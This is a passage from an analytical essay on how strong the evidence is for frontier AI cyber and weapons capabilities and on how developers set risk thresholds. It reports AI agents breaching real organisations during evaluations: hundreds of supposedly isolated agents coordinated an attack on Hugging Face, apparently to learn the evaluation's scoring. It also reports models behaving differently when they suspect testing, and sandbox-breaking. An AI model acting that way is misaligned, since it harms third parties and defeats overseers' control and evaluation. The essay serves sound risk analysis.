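The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to show that the newer version was better, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed that range before, so the improvement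 was probably real.

A failure on a range can also be hard to interpret. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI could not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reports that when a model fails on either range, AISI can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or can't keep to a plan through such a long attack.

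### What AISI left out

AISI acknowledges that its ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

Given these omissions, AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it has access, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This is a reasonable reading of the results, although even the claim about weakly defended networks generalises from very few examples. The ten runs on The Last Ones were all attempts on the same network, and AISI had made sure there was a way through it.

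We can't work out from these results how much difference a defender would make. Suppose a model completes an undefended range in 60% of runs, and we add a security team that has a 1% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The model would then succeed in about 43% of runs. If the team's chance at each step were 5%, the model would succeed in about 12% of runs, and at 10% it would succeed in about 2%. These figures assume that every step is equally noticeable and that the model doesn't change its behaviour.

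Simulations without defenders, such as Palisade's experiments, also don't test whether an agent can avoid detection. An agent that faces no penalty for raising alerts has no reason to avoid them, so raising many alerts doesn't show that it couldn't have avoided them.

### Real systems with their own defences

Irregular, an AI security company, tests models on real systems instead. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes Irregular's benchmark, FrontierCyber, whose targets include phones, databases, online services and live networks. Each target keeps its usual defences. Irregular plants no weaknesses and gives the models no hints about where to look.

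The drawback of unsolved targets is that nobody knows beforehand how hard they are or what a failure means. Irregular estimates the difficulty from factors such as how many people have already searched the system for flaws and how many steps an attack would need, then compares its estimates with the results. It also sets tripwires to detect partial success. For example, a web browser shouldn't be able to see which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches its goal.

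Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite. These rates measure success against systems with real defences, which The Last Ones could not do. But they depend on the targets Irregular chose, and would be lower if more of the challenges were Elite. The defences that Help Net Security mentions, such as passwords and barriers between programs, are built into the systems and don't include a person who notices an intruder and shuts them out.

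The results also go out of date. An update can fix the flaw a model used, making the challenge harder, while a secret flaw can become public within a week, making it much easier. Irregular therefore attaches each score to a dated snapshot of the system.

### A hardened company network

AISI's own harder range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. The models started without login details and had to take control of the company's research systems.

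GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended one other run early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

A model can be very good at attacking a weakly defended network and still fail against a hardened one. The most direct evidence is Sol's performance on two simulated ranges. In AISI's July comparison, which The Decoder reported, Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, the weakly defended range, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. But it fell far short of a reliable attack on Zero Energy, the hardened range.

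That gap didn't last long. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five-hour run was the fastest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

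When the models met an obstacle, they formed hypotheses about how the system worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes it much less plausible that the models succeeded by recognising a well-known flaw and recalling how to use it, as a model might on a network with planted weaknesses.

Zero Energy still differs from a real company's network. The features below come from Help Net Security and from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Some probably made the attack easier and others harder.

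| Feature of the test | Probable effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Automated protection on each machine, but no security team | Easier than against a company with a team |
| A configuration error that let the models reach protected systems from the start | Easier |
| One Windows protection turned off, and no recent software updates | Easier than on a fully protected, up-to-date network |
| No internet access for the models | Harder |
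| No neglected old systems | Harder |
| No real users | Unclear: nobody to deceive, but nobody to notice anything odd |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

The configuration error is the most serious of these because it removed one of the target's own defences. AISI had meant the models to break in through the outer machines first, but Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models instead started from a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test both starting positions.

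The effect of the missing security team is harder to assess because it depends on how fast the team would respond. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra could begin at 5 p.m., when the staff go home, and finish before 9 the next morning. A company that reads its alerts at the start of the working day would be too late to stop the attack, while one that watches its network all night might stop it in the first hour.

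Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. These conclusions can both be true, because Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. "Defended" systems range from those of a company that has lost track of what it has connected to the internet to those of a bank whose security staff keep watch all night, and an attacker who doesn't need a particular target can choose a poorly defended one.

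### Safeguards on the model

Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that researchers thought the findings supported classing both Astra models as "Critical" on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, but a customer using the public version would have to get past them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of such attempts, up from 59% for Sol.

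Even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working. But OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder. An attack like the one on Zero Energy would also need a long series of answers.

This obstacle disappears if someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that public-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expects public-weight models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. The target's defences would then be the main remaining obstacle.

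### Breaches of real organisations

In 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations during evaluations without being asked to. The largest known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

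At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

AISI also had an incident, in a test that gave agents internet access. Its August report identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One action was a malicious contribution to a software project, which its human maintainer rejected. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed.

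A breach is better evidence of competence than any test of separate skills because, like Dharmakīrti's smoke, it is an effect that shows its causes were present. If agents broke into a company, they were able to do so with the tools and access they had at the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got past whatever defences it had. We can conclude this without asking whether a proxy task was realistic or a list of conditions was complete.

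A successful attack shows only what the system that carried it out can do. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents that ran on a leading developer's computers and could share what they learned. It doesn't show that a single agent could have done the same, or that a criminal could afford to run 700.

How much a missing obstacle weakens the evidence depends on which obstacle it was. A misconfigured evaluation that lets a model reach the internet removes a barrier the developer had put around the model, but it doesn't affect the target organisation's defences. An ordinary attacker has internet access anyway, so this kind of error does little to weaken the evidence about competence. The error in Zero Energy weakens the result more because it was in the target's own defences. Disabled safeguards weaken only claims about ordinary customers, who don't get the model in that form.

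Detection can stop an attack only if someone acts on it in time, so the organisations' ability to detect an attack may not have protected them either. Hugging Face disclosed the breach quickly, three days after it ended, but the agents had already been inside. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in a statement on the incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

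### Why the incidents don't give a success rate

News reports of three breached organisations would look the same whether the models had made three attempts or three thousand. To calculate a success rate, we would have to know how many attempts failed, but companies rarely announce failed attacks and may not even notice them.

Some successes are probably also missing. If an agent enters a network quietly and takes nothing of value, the intrusion may go unreported. The developers can look for such cases in their own records, but those cover only the agents they were running. It is therefore unclear whether the known incidents make models look more or less dangerous than they are.

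In AISI's figures, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That figure is closer to a propensity than a success rate, since the 19 actions include at least one that failed, the rejected contribution. Even a full list of which actions worked would cover only the targets those agents happened to choose. An agent looking for a way in will tend to pick a weak target, so its success rate there would overstate its chances against a strong one.

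The maintainer's rejection is one of the few recorded cases in which a human defender stopped a model. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had anyone who could have done so. A single case can't show how often other maintainers would do the same, or whether the agent would have succeeded with a better disguised contribution.

Evidence of this kind should become rarer if evaluators do their work well. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October with monitoring during the runs and tighter limits on internet access. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. These precautions protect real people, but evaluators will learn less about how models fare against defences built by others.

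### When a new model is released and nothing happens

People also draw conclusions from the lack of incidents. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

The sceptics' argument doesn't show what the models can do, because it infers that causes are absent from the absence of their effect, an inference Dharmakīrti considered invalid. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have turned attackers away, for example, or defenders may have stopped the attacks. The argument is much stronger against the separate prediction that releasing such a model would soon lead to disaster.

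## How do developers and governments decide when the evidence stays incomplete?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before anyone can see what people will do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for this decision, with its own capability thresholds. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, because the thresholds differ in whose competence they concern and which obstacles they take into account.

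### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses the upper one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic asks whether the model would let a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

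Anthropic has therefore written a bottleneck into CB-2. It also requires that the team be able to complete the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. A model could meet the first requirement but not the second if it replaced the specialists but the team still failed to spread the agent. The policy measures the model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could argue that its model adds nothing because last year's models already gave the same help.

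OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cyber security if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. This definition covers what the model and its tools can do, and a model that could take over only neglected networks would not meet it.

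The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how likely the harm is, so this threshold accounts for obstacles that the other two companies' thresholds leave out. If every DNA supplier started screening its orders, the same model could drop below the level. The company's own safeguards don't count at this stage, because the framework has a separate step for assessing "inherent" risk before mitigation.

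| Threshold | Whose competence? | Obstacles that count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training, using the model | Their lack of expertise |
| Anthropic, new weapons (CB-2) | A well-funded team, using the model | The shortage of leading specialists, and the technical steps up to spreading the agent |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | The model, with little or no human guidance | The defences of well-protected targets |
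| Google DeepMind, weapons | People with low to medium resources, using the model | Anything outside the company that makes the harm less likely |

None of these definitions includes a standard of proof, such as how likely it must be that a model has the competence before the company treats the threshold as crossed. Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will settle the question. Once a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that using the product or stealing the weights won't make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Safeguards count in that argument, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

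A standard of proof also has to account for how hard testers tried to elicit the capability. In METR's survey of developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only seven policies cover elicitation, while twelve cover accountability.

### Three decisions about weapons and hacking

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters on dangerous biology questions and stronger protection for the model's weights. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed release with weaker safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. To use weaker safeguards, Anthropic therefore had to show that the model lacked the dangerous capabilities.

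Anthropic couldn't meet that burden for Claude Opus 4. In its planning trial, the model raised people's scores about two and a half times, well short of the fivefold mark. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Its tests had not shown that novices would be unable to make a weapon with the model's help, and under its own policy that was enough to require stronger safeguards.

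OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) cites expert judgement and a few days of internal evaluations that showed large advances in programming and cyber security. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the model as Critical.

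Although the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It had to work out much of this response at short notice. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that the framework did not specify what OpenAI would do about a model at a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the preliminary finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework.

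In September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, which is a stronger claim because it means Astra has the competence. Irregular's results give this some support, and the best public evidence came three months later, when Astra took over AISI's hardened network from the inside. OpenAI's August precautions therefore look well judged in hindsight, but they would have been reasonable even if Astra had turned out weaker.

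In June, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although the model's *System Card* (2026) states that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These two statements are compatible because a model can speed up a team's work considerably without substituting for a specialist the team lacks.

The outcome depended on the threshold's wording, however. If the threshold had required only that the model significantly help well-resourced teams, Mythos 5 would have crossed it by Anthropic's own finding. Anthropic (2026) lists a revision of this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the decision, and says the purpose was to track the threat more closely. That may well be right, since replacing scarce experts describes a bottleneck better than "help" does. But a company that redefines a threshold shortly before applying it should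 expect outsiders to ask how the model would have fared under the old definition.

Anthropic also placed the burden of proof differently at the two thresholds. With Claude Opus 4, it assumed that the model might have crossed the lower threshold because it couldn't show otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. Anthropic holds this second judgement "with some uncertainty", but still did not treat the model as if it had crossed the higher threshold. There could be a good reason for the difference, such as a much lower probability or much more expensive safeguards.

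### The same data under two standards of proof

A dispute in November 2026 shows how much the standard of proof can matter. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help, if automation is a plausible cause. In February, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

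By November, Anthropic estimated the rate at 1.88 times the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the result was 2 or more in 32 of the 100 times Anthropic refitted its statistical model. If we read that as roughly a one in three chance that the model had met the threshold, Anthropic's conclusion was right by a "more likely than not" standard, but by the standard it had applied to Claude Opus 4, it should have acted as if the threshold had been met.

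The day after it released the model, Anthropic told investors that it had in fact met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The rate of progress depends on the whole company, including its researchers, computers and unreleased models, so it makes little sense to ask whether Mythos 5.2 alone meets such a threshold.

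METR, an outside organization, had also just examined Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That comparison uses a different baseline, so it doesn't settle whether the threshold had been met, but it makes it hard to defend a confident claim that it hadn't.

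### When is it worth acting without proof?

Putting safeguards on an AI model is like bringing in the hay when it looks like rain, where a farmer gives up an afternoon to avoid losing the whole crop. Suppose the safeguards cost C and have probability p of preventing a loss of L. On average they save pL, so they are worth having if pL is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/L.

In an example with invented numbers, a year of strong safeguards costs $200 million, including engineering and the value of the legitimate work that the filters block, and an attack would cost $100 billion. The ratio of cost to loss, C/L, is then 0.2%.

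To find p, suppose evaluators estimate a 20% chance that the model makes novices competent to carry out the attack. If it does, they estimate a 2% chance that someone will carry out an attack within the year that they couldn't have managed without it. They also estimate that the safeguards would stop 80% of such attacks. Then p is 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.80, or 0.32%. On average, the safeguards would prevent $320 million in harm and cost $200 million, so the developer should impose them even though the model probably doesn't make novices competent.

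If the chance of competence were only 5%, the average saving would be $80 million, and the safeguards wouldn't be worth it. They break even at 12.5%. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a good reason to act only if it means the probability is high enough, and developers rarely publish a probability.

The 2% in this example accounts for everything that may keep a competent person from causing the harm, such as a lack of motive, money or materials. Proof of competence would raise the first estimate from 20% to 100% but leave the 2% unchanged.

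All three estimates are guesses, and a tenfold error in any of them could reverse the decision. A critic can also object that people can justify any precaution this way by imagining a large enough loss. But more drastic precautions are harder to justify because they cost more. Stopping AI development altogether would mean giving up medical and scientific benefits worth far more than $200 million, so justifying it would require a much higher probability, a much larger loss, or both.

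A more practical problem is that a developer deciding alone pays most of C, in lost customers and engineers' time, while the victims of an attack bear most of L. If the developer in the example expected to pay only $1 billion of the $100 billion, its own C/L would be 20%, far above p. A company that cares only about its profits would then release the model without the safeguards, even though the calculation based on the full loss supports using them. Governments might therefore not want to leave the precautions to developers.

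### The cost to legitimate users

Biologists who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them ask many of the questions a terrorist would, so filters that can't tell the two apart block both. Anthropic admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its announcement of the June release, that the safeguards on the public version, Claude Fable 5, would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but an average over all users doesn't show how often they stopped biologists.

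Anthropic soon relaxed the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In November, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Blocked users get an answer from an older model, and organisations can apply for access to the less restricted version.

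These figures support the objection, since Anthropic proved willing to do without most of the biology blocks in June. They also support the reply that the cost of precaution, C, can fall quickly once a model is in use. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, a lower C makes precaution reasonable at a lower probability. In the example, halving C would reduce the break-even chance of competence from 12.5% to 6.25%. Excessive strictness is also the easier mistake to correct, because a developer can relax its filters later but can't take back a weapon already made with its model's help.

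### Thresholds that stop making a difference

If evaluators can almost never rule out a dangerous competence, a threshold soon applies to every new model and no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic came close to this conclusion. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's view that biology tests could neither exclude nor demonstrate a high risk, which made thresholds hard to use as red lines. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to stop training whenever adequate safeguards weren't ready. It now commits to delay over a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

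Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy ultimately relies on trust if it is built on flexibility and strong arguments and the company can change it at any time. His comments on Mythos 5.2 give an example. Anthropic asked teams of specialists to plan difficult biological projects with the model's help. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misjudged which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and asks what result would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion.

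Before running the test, a developer could commit to treating CB-2 as crossed if, for instance, two independent teams produced plans that scored 7 or more for feasibility. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could see whether the developer had kept its commitment.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which lead to proportionate assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level (Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). With this earlier stage, less depends on any single judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicit decisions about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which a developer can make even when it is uncertain about the model's capability.

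### Arguing that the whole arrangement is safe

Developers are increasingly using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers make similar arguments for nuclear plants and aircraft. A safety case can draw on a model's inability to cause the harm, its lack of any tendency to do so, and the obstacles around it, so the case may still be sound when one of these is uncertain.

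Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this structure, although Anthropic doesn't present it as a formal safety case. It makes eight main claims about the danger that a model might act harmfully of its own accord. One, about competence, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Another is that severe hidden misalignment (harmful tendencies that testers have missed) is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The seventh claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, plays the same role as Dharmakīrti's premise that a set of causes is complete, and it is just as hard to establish.

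The argument is weaker than it looks if a single fault undermines several claims. One possible fault, which Anthropic lists, is that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could distort the evidence about both its competence and its tendencies. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which strengthens this concern.

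Mowshowitz sees another danger in how Anthropic updates the argument for each release by describing only what has changed. With Mythos 5.2, the claim about covert abilities became weaker, but Anthropic considered its conclusion secure because other claims also supported it. Such reasoning may be correct for each release and still mislead over ten releases if nobody checks whether the original argument is still persuasive. Anthropic plans to have outside experts review its reports, which would help if they reviewed the whole argument.

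### Which obstacles can people count on?

Any argument that a competent system won't cause harm relies on obstacles, and they differ in who can remove them and how quickly.

| Obstacle | Who can remove it | How quickly | What else tends to fail with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Anyone with the weights, or with a prompt that works | Hours to days | Often nothing |
| Filters and account monitoring | The developer, or anyone who can evade them | Minutes to weeks | Both, if one disguise fools them |
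| Secrecy of the weights | A thief, or the developer by publishing them | At once, and permanently | Refusal, filters and monitoring |
| A novice's lack of skill | The novice, perhaps with a better model's help | Weeks to years | Often nothing |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers and governments | Usually slowly, but one careless supplier may be enough | Often nothing |
| Defences of a computer network | Its owner, or an intruder who finds a flaw | Minutes to months | Other networks with the same flaw |

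The last column matters most when a developer relies on several layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes overlapping protections that should limit the harm if one of them fails. If refusal, filters and monitoring each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. But if there is also a 5% chance that the attacker has stolen the weights, which removes all three layers, the chance of getting through rises to about 5.1%, or about 51 times as high. Better protection of the weights would then reduce the risk much more than a fourth filter would.

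Both companies seem to have drawn this lesson. OpenAI writes that the attack on Hugging Face showed why it should not rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computing environment). It now trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. On the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

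Developers also have to test their safeguards against attackers like those they may face. Anthropic used to look for weaknesses in its filters partly by paying members of the public to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company may later face more sophisticated attackers than these methods can simulate, such as large state-backed teams. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had met the company's goal of matching or exceeding everything the paid participants found. This is useful evidence about attacks by amateurs and small groups, but a state-backed team might still do better than both the system and the participants.

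### Four months later

A simple test of an obstacle's durability is whether it would still be there if anyone could download the weights of an equally capable model. DNA screening, controls on reagents and well-defended networks would be, but refusal training, filters, account monitoring and the secrecy of one company's weights would not.

The question is practical because Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that models with public weights were only about four months behind the leading ones. At that lag, a model with public weights would match GPT-6 Astra by early 2027, since OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026. Amodei puts the gap between leading American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Neither figure measures the lag in a particular dangerous ability, which could be longer if developers of public models remove hazardous material from the training data, or shorter if they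 specialise in the relevant skill.

Safeguards on a closed model are still worth having until an equally capable model with public weights arrives. In the example above, they cost $200 million and save $320 million over a year. If the public model arrives after four months and attackers switch to it, the safeguards save only about $107 million, so keeping them for the whole year isn't worth the cost. Keeping them for only the first four months is worth it, because that costs about $67 million. Software companies can also use those months to fix flaws, and suppliers can use them to improve their screening, which the calculation leaves out.

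A developer may argue for lifting its safeguards because its model adds little to a risk that others have already created. This argument is dangerous if every developer uses it, because each claim can be true while the developers together keep the risk high. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of reasoning but requires the company to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees it must approve the report.

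### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, they decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and leave a safety margin for the limitations of their tests and safeguards. Their evaluators must try to elicit as much capability from the model as likely attackers could. A developer can't meet these duties just by saying that nobody has proved its model dangerous.

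American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. In his first article on Anthropic's new policy, Mowshowitz counts the laws' adoption of safety frameworks among the original policy's successes.

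California law doesn't set the thresholds or the standard of proof. A developer that defines its threshold narrowly has to act in fewer cases, and it can change the definition if it publishes the new version with its reasons. But the law gives outsiders a text they can hold the company to. Someone who thinks Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.2 can compare the decision with the published definition, as Mowshowitz did.

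Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggesting legislation based on five principles, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies. Mathur reports that developers would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step, or a commercial release, if they considered the risk unacceptable. The regulator would then have to decide how much doubt about a dangerous competence is enough to stop a model, but it would have less reason than the developer to ignore losses that fall on other people.
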